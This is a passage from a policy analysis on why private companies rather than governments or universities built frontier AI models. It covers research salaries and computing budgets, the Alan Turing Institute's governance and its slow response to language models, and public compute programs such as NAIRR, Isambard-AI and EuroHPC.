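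The companies may also have misjudged the return. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's annual free cash flow, the money left after its investments, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13 percent of its market value in one day of October 2026, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Microsoft, however, said that demand still exceeded what it could supply. Firms act on the returns they expect, so expected profit would still explain why companies built these models even if a crash followed. But a crash might end the spending, which is a risk for a state that relies on companies to build frontier models.

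### Researchers followed the computers and the pay

The University of Toronto team was an early example of a general movement of AI researchers into industry. Ahmed, Wahed and the MIT researcher Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of new AI PhDs taking jobs in industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to almost 70 percent in 2020.

Pay was one reason companies built the largest models. In 2016 OpenAI was still a nonprofit, but it paid Sutskever, by then its research director, more than $1.9 million that year, according to its tax filing. The top of the US government's general pay scale was about $160,000. The gap was far larger than Bush had in mind when he warned about federal pay rules. In 2025 The New York Times reported that Meta had offered a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral program about $250 million over four years.

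Researchers also wanted companies' computers, because working at a university had become a disadvantage for studying the largest models. Besiroglu and colleagues found that in 2021, teams with company authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did. About 30 percent of the company teams had better hardware than the best-equipped academic team.

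Universities were also short of engineers, so buying them more chips would not have been enough to train the largest models. Training on thousands of chips means splitting one model across many machines, keeping them synchronized and restarting the work when hardware fails. This takes permanent specialist staff, but much university research in the field depends on doctoral students who work alone or in small groups and leave after a few years.

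Companies could pay more than universities for the same skills because they spent more on computing, and the researchers they hired made further spending more productive. A researcher who cuts the cost of a $100 million training run by 5 percent saves $5 million, which makes a seven-figure salary easy to justify. The same researcher would save $5,000 on a university project with a $100,000 computing budget.

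### Procurement, grants and doubts about scaling

Besides returns to investment, slow public purchasing may help explain why companies built the largest models. The US Department of Energy announced the contract for El Capitan in August 2019, and the machine first appeared in the world rankings in November 2024. xAI said it had installed the first 100,000 chips of Colossus in 122 days. The performance of the leading machine doubles every nine months, so it grows by a factor of about 100 during a five-year delay.

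But slow buying cannot explain the years before 2023, when the largest known machines were publicly owned. Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Summit, which the US government already owned in 2019, could have done that in under three days at 40 percent of its maximum speed, the rate that Pilz and colleagues assume for training runs. Even at 10 percent, it would have needed less than two weeks. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which Frontier could in theory have done in about 40 days. Real runs would have been slower, and OpenAI also needed far more computing for experiments than for the final run. Still, the government had machines of the right size. It had built them for many branches of science, and each project got a limited share of the time. Nobody had the job of using one to train the best possible language model.

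Small research grants help explain why universities did not build the largest models, but they explain less about why governments did not. A typical National Science Foundation grant pays for a professor and a few students. Besiroglu and colleagues note that even the middle-sized language models of the late 2010s could cost too much for academic projects, while the widely used models of the early 2020s cost tens of millions of dollars to train. But governments haveound money for expensive science before. European states and their partners spent several billion dollars on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in 2024, which any large state could have afforded. Its models have been competitive, though somewhat behind the best.

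Physicists got their accelerator partly because they agreed that they needed it, but AI researchers did not agree about scale. In mid-2022 Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed 480 researchers in language processing, most of them academics. Only 17 percent agreed that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Researchers could reject this strong claim and still expect larger models to be much better, but a funding agency that relied on expert advice would not have heard a clear call for one giant model. Academics also had less incentive to build one, because they get less credit for making a known method larger than for inventing a new one, whereas a company can profit from small improvements in a familiar method.

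Some researchers did want to train large models, and in France public money helped them do it. In 2022 an international group of volunteers, organized by the company Hugging Face, trained BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model, on a French public supercomputer with a computing grant worth about €3 million. BLOOM used slightly more compute than GPT-3 but came out two years later, by which time Google had trained a model with roughly six times as much. The grant could not also pay for a larger successor, and BLOOM earned no revenue to fund one.

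In 2016, the White House worried that a few organizations would control the best data. Such control probably mattered less than the White House expected, at least at first. OpenAI trained GPT-3 largely on an archive of web pages that the nonprofit Common Crawl makes available to anyone.

In 2019 and 2020, governments and universities had the machines to train large models and the price was still low, so doubt about scaling may explain why they did not try. By 2023 the doubt had weakened, but the price had risen and procurement had become a real obstacle. China was a partial exception, since its government-backed laboratories trained a notable fraction of the large models built outside companies.

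### What universities went on doing

Universities remained the largest source of published research. Stanford HAI credits them with 68.1 percent of AI publications in 2024, against 12.4 percent for government institutions and 11.5 percent for companies. They also wrote most of the 100 most-cited papers each year, while the number from companies fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Company secrecy may explain part of this fall, and recent papers are still accumulating citations. The figure of six also excludes joint work. Google researchers contributed to seven of the top 100 papers of 2024, and Microsoft researchers to five.

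Academics did change what they studied. Besiroglu and colleagues examined about 1.2 million machine-learning publications from 2012 to 2021 and found that university-only teams became less well represented in topics where words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" grew more common. Many academics turned to models that companies had already trained. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and the number of NeurIPS papers about it and its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. This work depends on companies continuing to release models, but researchers have learned a good deal from it about how such models behave and where they fail.

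University researchers also produced methods that the largest models use. In 2022 a group based mainly at Stanford published FlashAttention, which runs the transformer's central operation while moving much less data inside the chip. It soon became standard in training large models. The image generator Stable Diffusion was based on a method from researchers in Munich and Heidelberg, and the company Stability AI supplied the computing power to train it at full scale. Developing both methods took a few skilled people and modest equipment, which universities still had.

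## The Alan Turing Institute, a national AI institute run through universities

In 2014 British ministers decided to create a national institute for data science and chose universities to run it. In that year's Budget the finance minister, George Osborne, announced £42 million over five years for an institute in memory of Alan Turing, the mathematician and codebreaker. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which distributes public research grants, selected Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick from more than 20 universities that entered a competition. The Alan Turing Institute opened in 2015 with headquarters in the British Library in London, and in 2017 it added AI to its remit at the government's request.

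Much of what outsiders know about the institute's inner workings comes from *How not to build an AI Institute* (2025), an essay by the technology policy writer Alex Chalmers, who interviewed current and former staff, research funders, academics and civil servants. Chalmers is a harsh critic and quotes most of them anonymously, so the essay's figures are more useful than its attacks on the institute.

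### Why the universities got the job

Britain has historically spent about 80 percent of its non-business research money through universities, compared with 40 to 60 percent in many similar countries. Chalmers traces this to choices that governments of both main parties made from the 1980s onward. Tony Blair's first government, for example, decided to close and partly privatize the Defence Evaluation and Research Agency, then the country's largest government research body.

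The rules for grants also favor universities. Since 2002, research councils have typically paid only 80 percent of a project's full cost. For a £1 million project, the university has to find the other £200,000, which it can take from international students' fees or from its share of an annual block grant of about £2 billion. An independent laboratory has neither source of income. By 2014, universities were therefore almost the only bodies in Britain that could afford to take on a new institute. One senior academic told Chalmers that EPSRC wanted the institute but did not want long-term responsibility for funding and governing it. The arrangement was close to what Bush had recommended in 1945.

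### Part-time fellows and returning money

By 2021 the institute had 369 Turing fellows, academics who kept their main jobs at their universities. Many worked at the institute for no more than a couple of days a week. A former employee described them to Chalmers as "a set of sole traders" with little reason to work together. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge computer scientist involved from 2014, gives a friendlier account with a similar diagnosis. In the slides for his talk *Ten Years of Turing* (2025), he recalls that the institute pushed competing universities to cooperate but had too little money to change how they behaved. Most of the universities kept some of their research out of the institute.

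Each founding university paid about £1 million a year and expected to get it back in grants. According to Chalmers, the five founders paid £5 million in 2019 and received £9.8 million, while the universities that had joined later paid £8 million and received less than £4 million. The founders also held most of the board seats and had veto rights.

A board like this has much more reason to divide the money among professors at the member universities than to put most of it into one large project run by full-time engineers in London, which is roughly what training a large model requires. The institute also did a lot of commercial work, such as forecasting demand for flights with British Airways and improving game recommendations for Samsung. Chalmers does not dispute the quality of this work, but asks why a national institute was doing it when companies could have hired the academics directly.

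In its 2021 *AI Roadmap*, the UK AI Council, an independent committee that advised the government, praised the institute as a national champion but warned that its membership model inadvertently excluded excellent research teams. The council asked for a "truly national institute" with more regional activity and assured long-term funding. These changes would have made the institute fairer to other universities without making it any more like a frontier lab.

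### The charge that it missed language models

In June 2023, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Tony Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague published *A New National Purpose* through Blair's policy institute. They wrote that the government's advisory channels had not noticed the transformer or its use in large language models until ChatGPT was in the headlines, and that the latest AI strategies of the Turing Institute, the University of Cambridge and the government made "little to no mention" of such models. They wanted the government to wind down the Turing Institute's functions and fund a national laboratory called Sentinel, which would research and test safe AI.

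Martin Goodson, then at the Royal Statistical Society, called the institute "at best irrelevant to the development of modern AI in the UK". Chalmers wrote in a 2025 essay that the institute's output had not mentioned language models until early 2023. That claim is probably too sweeping, because the institute had hundreds of fellows who also published through their own universities. The essay also gives details that are easier to check, such as that the institute's 2023 conference had only one talk on generative AI, given by Gary Marcus, a well-known skeptic.

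The institute's own strategy, *Turing 2.0*, mostly supports the charge. It came out in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT, and Chalmers found one reference to large language models in its 66 pages. The institute had presumably drafted much of it before ChatGPT appeared, but GPT-3 had been on sale since 2020, and a strategy for the next several years of AI research should have discussed it.

In September 2023 the Alan Turing Institute told a House of Lords inquiry into language models, in written evidence, that these models had interested AI researchers for years before ChatGPT. Jean Innes, its incoming chief executive, said much the same in person, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023). This was true, but it made it harder to excuse the fact that the institute's earlier strategy did not mention language models.

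The Lords also asked how the models would develop over the next three years. The institute did not expect a major technological breakthrough, except perhaps from combining text with images and other kinds of data. But it expected companies to keep building larger models, and warned that nobody understood how scaling worked in practice or could predict what those models would do. These caveats proved more accurate than the forecast, as frontier models were proving new theorems by the end of the three years.

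Ian Hogarth, an investor who chaired the government's new Frontier AI Taskforce, was bolder at the same hearing. He thought the computing power used for each model might grow as much as a millionfold within a decade and that language models were, if anything, "underhyped".

Chalmers criticizes the AI Council for leaving language models out of its 2021 roadmap, and none of the roadmap's 16 recommendations mentions them. Yet the introduction credits recent advances in vision, speech and language to increases in data, network size and computing power "by factors of a million or more". The council knew what had driven progress but did not ask what would happen if companies kept making such increases, or whether a public body should be able to do the same.

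### What the institute's defenders say

Sir Adrian Smith, then the institute's director, called Blair and Hague's comments "ill-informed" and said they had not consulted widely, Times Higher Education reported. Smith pointed to the institute's work with industry and the public sector, and argued that the government needed a trusted adviser on AI more than ever. This was only a partial answer, because the institute could have had a crucial role in applying AI to national problems and still have missed the main development in the field.

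The institute's scientific record is a better defense. An independent panel that reviewed the institute for EPSRC in 2023 saw strong evidence of high-quality research. EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) cites the institute's methods for verifying that AI models are fair and its digital twins, which are computer models of real systems such as energy grids. The panel also singled out the Research Engineering Group, the institute's in-house team of programmers. Crowcroft's highlights include an AI system for weather prediction.

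Even Chalmers makes an exception for the defense and security program, which has its own staff and research agenda. Its best-known part is the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), which a security researcher at Google DeepMind called "the best bit of Turing". Chalmers attributes its success to having the fewest academics and the closest ties to the intelligence agencies. Having a definite customer, which the rest of the institute lacked, may have helped the program just as much.

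CETaS has not fully adopted the frontier labs' view of AI either. In a report described in *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026), CETaS argues that future breakthroughs are unlikely to come from scale alone and that Britain should prepare for several possible futures. That is sensible, but senior British academics doubted in the 2010s that deep learning would scale, and their doubt served the government badly.

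The institute's senior researchers also argued that language models had taken the whole world by surprise. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, then its director of foundational AI research, said in 2023 that "hindsight is a wonderful thing". Chalmers replies that British newspapers covered OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019, and that Hogarth and Nathan Benaich discussed language models in their widely read *State of AI Report* the same year. Anyone in the field could have known about the models, but few expected them to become so capable so quickly. The institute's doubts about scaling were common among academics, as the 2022 survey of language researchers showed, but the government had funded a national institute partly so that it would know more than the average academic.

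### A review, a minister's letter and another review

The panel's 2023 review, which EPSRC published in March 2024, praised the institute's research but harshly criticised almost everything else. It found that financial oversight was not good enough to show how the institute spent all its public money. Some researchers felt shut out, and others saw the institute as a competitor. Nobody had defined how the institute should work for government. The panel still recommended at least £15 million a year in core funding, on four conditions: a new governance structure, clarity about the aims of the *Turing 2.0* strategy, a business plan and a five-year financial plan.

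The panel worked between May and December 2023, at the height of public interest in ChatGPT, but the executive summary of its review does not mention language models. The panel endorsed the strategy's three "grand challenges" of defense, the environment and health care. This suggests that the institute's funder was not asking for frontier research either.

Innes said in 2024 that the institute had already rewritten its constitution to meet the first condition. A year later, Chalmers wrote that the five founding universities still held a majority on the board. The reform may have changed less than Innes suggested, or Chalmers's essay may have been out of date, because it was about Wooldridge, who had left in 2024. The institute received a new £100 million settlement in 2024, but by early 2025 it was preparing to make large job cuts and end a quarter of its research projects.

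In July 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, wrote to the institute's board asking it to shift its focus to defense, national security and "sovereign capability", meaning technology that Britain controls itself. Chalmers, in UnHerd (2025), described the letter as an instruction to close the vast majority of research programs, but Lord Vallance, another minister, told Parliament in September that Kyle had proposed "a set of changes", according to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025). Employees alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding.

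Kyle had to write a letter because ministers do not choose the institute's chief executive or set its strategy. EPSRC holds most of the power, and under a 2017 law, ministers cannot interfere in individual funding decisions once they have approved the overall strategy for public research. Parliament wrote the law to protect scientists from political pressure, but it also meant that the government could not easily tell its national AI institute what to work on.

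The institute partly gave way. On August 15, 2025 it agreed to "step up" its defense work, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025), but told the government it would continue its environmental and health care work. Meanwhile, staff complained to the charity regulator about a "toxic internal culture". By mid-September Innes had resigned and the prime minister had replaced Kyle. In October the institute announced a program to protect energy, transport and utilities from cyberattacks, and another to improve environmental forecasting, according to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025).

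In April 2026, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that oversees EPSRC, published the results of another independent review in *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. UKRI again praised the science but reported that the institute's strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory". The panel wanted a single mission with national resilience, security and defense at its core. It also told the institute to bring back external scientific advice. The institute had until September to produce a plan for independent assessment.

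### A late attempt at language models

The institute now wants to train language models itself. In October 2026 it advertised for a scientist to lead this work at a salary of £96,000 to £115,000. The advertisement, *Distinguished Scientist, Sovereign Language Modelling*, warns that relying on foreign models limits Britain's ability to examine frontier systems closely enough for safety. The new team would do "medium-scale" training, so the institute is not trying to match the frontier labs. The scientist must also help find the money and computing power.

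Others have moved in the same direction. A British company, Cosine, is leading an attempt to build a model from scratch for banks, defense firms and other regulated businesses, and aims to have it in use by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE to build a “sovereign” AI*. In October 2026 the government's Council for Science and Technology called for a national plan for AI sovereignty because it feared that Britain would otherwise become merely a high-value customer for AI, according to Daws (2026) in *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*. The Tony Blair Institute has become more modest, and its *The UK Doesn’t Need Its Own ChatGPT* recommends a national laboratory for open-source AI instead.

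On November 30, 2026, Times Higher Education reported in *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* that a review had found "positive progress". The April verdict was "not yet satisfactory", so the institute could have improved and still be some way from good.

### Could a different institute have built a frontier model?

For a short time, the Turing Institute would have had enough money to build a model like BLOOM. The French computing grant for BLOOM, about €3 million, was a small fraction of the institute's founding budget. The institute also had a permanent engineering team, which most university departments lacked. But it had no computers of its own for such work, and Crowcroft lists this among the things it should have done differently.

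Crowcroft also says that around 2015 Edinburgh was refused the chance to build the first large language model because of the cost of storing a few terabytes of web pages. His claim is one line on a slide, and a model from before the transformer would not have been much like GPT-3. But a few ordinary hard drives can hold that much text, so if Crowcroft is right, the institute or its funders turned down a very cheap experiment.

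Staying at the frontier would have cost far more. Ben Brooks of Stability AI told the Lords that GPT-4 had cost something like $100 million, more than the institute's entire founding grant. If GPT-4's final training run made up as small a share of research computing as OpenAI's final runs did in 2024, the full cost would have been about $1 billion. Blair and Hague put all British government spending on AI at £200 million to £300 million a year, so one such model would have used up roughly three or four years of that spending.

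By 2025 the Turing Institute had spent a little over £250 million in total. Google DeepMind, also based in London, had a budget of about £1 billion a year before its 2023 merger with another Google team. Even with a different board, the institute could not have matched DeepMind's salaries. With better management it might have built one model close to the frontier in 2020 or 2021, and then fallen behind as BLOOM did.

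An early warning would have cost much less. A few people who read the scaling papers and tried out GPT-3 could have told ministers in 2020 that companies had found a predictable way to improve their models and were likely to spend heavily on it. The institute was not well organized to give such a warning quickly. A former government insider told Chalmers that the institute took 18 months to finish a Covid analysis that a competent team could have done in one month, and that the pandemic was over by the time it finished.

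Faster work alone would not have been enough, because the institute's senior researchers would also have had to believe the message. Chalmers argues that leading British computer scientists had made their names in logic-based AI and probabilistic modeling, and regarded deep learning as a glitzier version of work from the 1980s. If so, a better constitution and full-time contracts would have made the institute more efficient without correcting this misjudgment. It needed some people who had trained large models, or at least took them seriously, and in Britain many of those people worked at DeepMind.

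Innes told the Lords that Britain took 12 years to regulate in vitro fertilization after the first birth by the technique in 1978, and that it would not have that long for AI. In November 2023, the government set up a separate body to test frontier models. A convincing warning when GPT-3 came out would have given the government more than three extra years to hire staff and negotiate access to the models.

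## The National AI Research Resource and other public computing for AI

Like the Alan Turing Institute, most American universities lacked the computers to train large models. By 2020, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and others were pressing the government for a national research cloud, a pool of computing power that researchers anywhere in the country could use. Congress responded in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 by ordering a task force to design one, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). NAIRR is the main American attempt to narrow the gap in computing power that separates universities and public bodies from companies.

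### A target of $32 billion a year

The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018 and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, asked for far more money in its final report in March 2021. According to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a short analysis of federal research budgets by the think tank CSIS, the commission wanted the government to double its non-defense spending on AI research every year, reaching $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in fiscal 2026. That schedule implies about $2 billion in 2022, so four fifths of the increase between 2022 and 2026 would have come in the last two years.

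The commission seems to have based its $32 billion target on medical research spending rather than on the cost of building AI. SCSP, a think tank that Schmidt founded after the commission closed, notes that the government spends about that much on biomedical research (SCSP, 2024).

The actual figure for 2025 was roughly $3.3 billion. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized large increases in research budgets, but Congress then appropriated less than it had authorized. Still, $3.3 billion is three times what federal agencies reported for 2015, an increase of about 12 percent a year, although the two figures may not cover the same programs. White House officials had asked for a "steady increase" in 2016 and more or less got one. But spending grew much too slowly to keep up with the largest technology companies, four of which together now spend $32 billion on capital investments in about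 two weeks.

### What the task force asked for

The NAIRR task force had twelve members from universities, government and private organizations, including Li and Andrew Moore, who had left Carnegie Mellon for Google. Its report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Computers, data and software would take $2.25 billion of this, or $375 million a year, and most of the rest would pay for an organization to run the service at about $60 million a year. Federal agencies would pay supercomputing centers and cloud companies to provide the machines. A new round of $750 million every two years would keep the hardware current.

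The members based this budget on how much computing academics already used. They took one agency's spending from 2016 to 2021, added an allowance for requests it had been unable to meet, and calculated that just over $1 billion would have served about 19,000 users, or $53 million per thousand users. They then allowed for rapid growth in the number of AI researchers. This is a sensible way to plan a service for academics, but their past use was a poor guide to what a frontier lab was about to spend, because they had been designing their projects around the machines they could get.

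The task force did want some large-scale training. It asked for at least one machine able to train a model with a trillion parameters, and an initial capacity of 48 million to 60 million hours on computers with four graphics chips each. This would give 50,000 people 1,000 hours each. Alternatively, half could serve 25,000 people and the other half up to 40 teams a year, each working on a model of GPT-3's size. Each team would get around 600,000 hours, or about 2.5 million chip-hours. GPT-3's final training run would take about 700,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of the time, at 40 percent of maximum speed, so a team would also have had time for a good number of experiments.

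In 2020 such a system would have kept a few dozen university teams close to the frontier. By the time the plan came out in January 2023, GPT-3 was more than two years old. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4, trained with about 65 times as much compute as GPT-3.

Congress did not provide the money either. Members of both parties backed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish NAIRR in law, but it had not passed by September 2025, according to Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center*. A year later, NAIRR still had no permanent legal basis, as Trišović and Sivaloganathan noted in *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026).

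### How the pilot chooses projects

President Biden bypassed Congress in October 2023 by ordering the National Science Foundation (NSF) to start a pilot within 90 days. It opened in January 2024 with contributions from 11 federal agencies and 25 private partners, according to FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support*. The agencies mostly offered time on machines they had already paid for, including Summit, which the Energy Department switched off later in 2024. The companies offered cloud credits, software and access to their models.

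Researchers apply to the NAIRR pilot with a proposal of up to three pages. At least two reviewers judge whether the project is feasible, whether it needs NAIRR's resources and whether it fits the pilot's priorities, which include AI for scientific discovery and making AI easier to interpret and trust. A committee with a representative from every supplier then assigns successful projects to particular machines or services, and may grant less than the applicants requested. Applicants get an answer within three months and have a year to use what they receive, according to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026). For small trial projects, the pilot promises a decision in two weeks. Applicants must work in the United States and publish their results openly.

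NAIRR doesn't pay salaries, so applicants need another grant for the research itself. In 2024 the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* set no upper limit on requests, but typical ones appear to be small. Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, present two sample applications that they rate as excellent. One is for 50,000 hours on graphics chips and 25,000 on another kind of AI chip, and the other is for $16,000 of OpenAI's services over a year. NSF's showcase examples include an award of 5,000 hours to David Baker, a Nobel laureate who designs proteins (Bates, *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*).

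A100s running at 40 percent of their maximum speed perform about 2.2 × 10²² operations in 50,000 GPU-hours, which is around 7 percent of GPT-3's training compute and 0.1 percent of GPT-4's. That is enough to adapt an existing model or train a small one.

Even the whole pool is modest. The public machines that Dahan and colleagues listed in January 2026 had 1,360 chips of the H100 class, the generation after the A100, and a larger number of older ones. Together, the 1,360 chips would have needed about 14 months to train GPT-4. This assumes that they had no other users and sat in one building, but they are spread over five centers. In March 2025, xAI's Colossus had about 150 times their combined speed.

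### Gifts from the companies

At the start of the pilot, NSF expected federal agencies to contribute tens of millions of dollars and the private sector to contribute a similar amount, according to Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure*. Nvidia promised $30 million over two years, including $24 million of computing, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million of access to its models for research on safety, evaluation and effects on society, and Anthropic offered access to ten researchers working on climate change.

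So the companies whose lead NAIRR was meant to offset supplied about half of it, and they could stop contributing. By September 2025 the guide for applicants listed the clouds of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "On Pause", and all three were still paused in January 2026. Perhaps they had already provided everything they had promised. Other donors joined, including the cloud company Voltage Park, which announced a gift of a million H100 hours in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*. It would take only 114 chips running for a year to provide that many hours.

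The pilot survived the pause because it also had the public machines, so it depends on the donors more for size and variety than for its existence. The donors may matter more for what researchers study. Company representatives sit on the committee that matches projects to resources. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to keep their proposals hidden from the private partners, which helps anyone planning to expose faults in a partner's product. But researchers who want to test a closed model, which its developer keeps on its own servers, must get access from that developer.

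Trišović and Sivaloganathan looked for such effects in 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025 that cite large AI models. They compared the funding each paper acknowledged with how its authors used the models. Papers that acknowledged cloud or model credits from companies were less likely to use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Papers that acknowledged supercomputer time or donated hardware were more likely to use open-weight models and more likely to modify a model or build on it.

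This does not prove that credits steer researchers toward closed models, because a scientist who already wants to use GPT-4 has good reason to apply for OpenAI's credits. The study also could not identify any funding for nearly half the papers. But the hardware category includes donations from companies, so the pattern suggests that the form of a gift matters as well as who gives it. A researcher can run any model on a donated chip but can use credits for a company's model only on that model.

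### The operations center

The pilot was due to end in January 2026. The Trump administration kept it, and its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a "lean and sustainable" way of running it, as FedScoop reported. On September 1, 2026, the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that NSF had awarded it $35 million over five years for a NAIRR operations center, which it will run with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, the operations center will coordinate the suppliers, build a single website for applications, train users and move the pilot's functions into a permanent service.

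The award comes to $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force thought such an organization would need. (Tech Brew reported $35 million annually, but NSF had advertised that amount for the whole period.) It pays for running the service, so other budgets have to fund the computers. NSF announced a $100 million program for state and regional AI computing in August 2026. It is also paying for Horizon, a supercomputer in Texas that was due to start work in 2026 with a hundred times the AI capability of the largest previous NSF machine. But *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a paper on access to research funding, warns that the award behind ACCESS, NSF's older program for sharing supercomputers, ends in 2027.

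In its first two and a half years, the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators. Each may represent several people, sometimes a whole class, but the task force had planned for at least 25,000 researchers at the outset.

### How much frontier training the money would buy

In 2025 an H100 rented for about $2 an hour. At 40 percent of its maximum speed, it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a dollar buys roughly 7 × 10¹⁷. The table below applies this price to three yearly budgets, using 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4 and Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. The last column adds the cost of experiments, assuming final runs take up 9.6 percent of research computing, as they did at OpenAI in 2024.

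| Yearly budget | Amount | Final runs, GPT-4 size | Final runs, Grok 4 size | Grok 4 size, with experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task force's plan for computers, data and software | $375 million | 13 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Actual non-defense AI research, 2025 | $3.3 billion | 120 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Commission's target for 2026 | $32 billion | 1,100 | 46 | 4 |

These figures are generous, because they leave out salaries and assume that the government spends the entire budget on training. The final training run for a model of GPT-4's size now costs around $28 million, so a government that wanted to reach the frontier of 2023 could easily afford it. But the NAIRR budget, even if Congress had approved all of it, would have covered only a twentieth of the work behind a leading model of 2025, and the whole federal budget for non-defense AI research would have covered half. Only the commission's $32 billion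 would have let the government work on the scale of a frontier lab. Models released in late 2026 probably used even more compute than Grok 4.

### The Energy Department, Britain and the EU

The Energy Department already owned the largest American public supercomputers and has planned on a much larger scale than NSF. In October 2025 it announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips that it plans to build with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. A month later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, under which the department is to combine its supercomputers and scientific data and train AI models for research in areas such as energy and materials.

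An earlier Energy Department program with similar aims, called FASST, had never received full authorization or funding, according to *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025). In the department's newer partnerships, companies supply part of the capital and share the machines in return. This brings in chips much faster than an ordinary government purchase, but the government has to share its largest AI computers with the industry it may need to check. The mission is meant to speed up science, so it assigns nobody to build a general-purpose model to rival those of the frontier labs.

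Britain has concentrated its public compute in fewer places. The £250 million first stage of its AI Research Resource paid for two supercomputers, Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol. Isambard-AI has 5,448 H100-class chips, four times as many as all the public machines on the NAIRR list combined. It could in theory train a model of GPT-4's size in three and a half months, but many users share it, and the government's AI testing body has priority. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* that researchers from 43 universities ran 414 projects on the two machines.

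An official evaluation called the speed of construction "remarkable" and found that capacity had met demand so far, though there were signs of strain. About two fifths of the users surveyed said the machines had led to new products, services or other innovations, which is encouraging, but these users had received the computing for free.

The British government has pledged more than £1 billion to make the resource twenty times larger by 2030. That is growth of about 80 percent a year over five years. The leading company machines grew by 170 percent a year between 2019 and 2025, and if that continued, Britain would fall further behind even if it kept its pledge. Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in the world rankings in the year to November 2026.

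The EU has pooled its members' supercomputers in a joint body called EuroHPC. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the EU changed the rules in 2024 to let EuroHPC set up "AI Factories", which adapt publicly owned machines for AI training and offer them to European users. The largest of these machines, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips and could train a model of GPT-4's size in under a month. In 2025 the European Commission set out plans for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, at a cost of €20 billion in public and private money. Each would have half as many chips as Colossus had in March 2025, though the chips would be newer.

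### Models built with public money

A few Western groups have used public machines to train large language models. The most ambitious since BLOOM, a French-backed model released in 2022, is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released with the Swiss national supercomputing center in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is twenty times as many as GPT-3 took, but a third of the estimate for GPT-4, which was released more than two years before Apertus. Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 80 times as many operations as Apertus.

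The Swiss team, which was not trying to beat the frontier labs, published the parameters, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, so outsiders can investigate, for example, whether the model has memorized a particular text. Very few company models allow this. American public money supports similar work at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle. In August 2025 NSF and Nvidia promised the institute $152 million to build open models for science, slightly more than half of it from Nvidia.

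### Catching up or checking

Some supporters of public compute mainly want the state to remain a competitor in AI. SCSP argues that the private sector alone will not secure American leadership and that the government should fund "moonshots", though it adds that public money cannot and should not replace private capital. Training large public models also has a practical use, because people learn how such models fail partly by building them, and a country that trains none will have few experts to hire when it wants to question a company's claims. But by the sums above, anything less than the commission's budget would buy a model some years behind the best. Building that model might be enough to train experts, but a government could not use it to find out what the newest models can do.

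Others want enough researchers outside the companies to check the companies' work. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* argues that organizations with the most computing power also decide what gets evaluated. The task force hoped that wider access would help with auditing, testing and AI safety. CSIS lists interpretability, the study of how models work internally, among the subjects that bring too little short-term profit to any one company. This aim is far cheaper. The task force's $375 million a year would pay for more than 20,000 projects the size of the $16,000 sample request.

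Checking is therefore the more realistic purpose for a program of NAIRR's size, but it requires more than computing power. NAIRR's credits give researchers roughly the access a paying customer has, which does not include a frontier model's parameters or permission to test it before release. Most of the projects NSF advertises have other purposes, such as designing battery materials or training AI on protein structures. One exception is a University of Utah project that tests how reliable language models remain after being compressed to save computing power.

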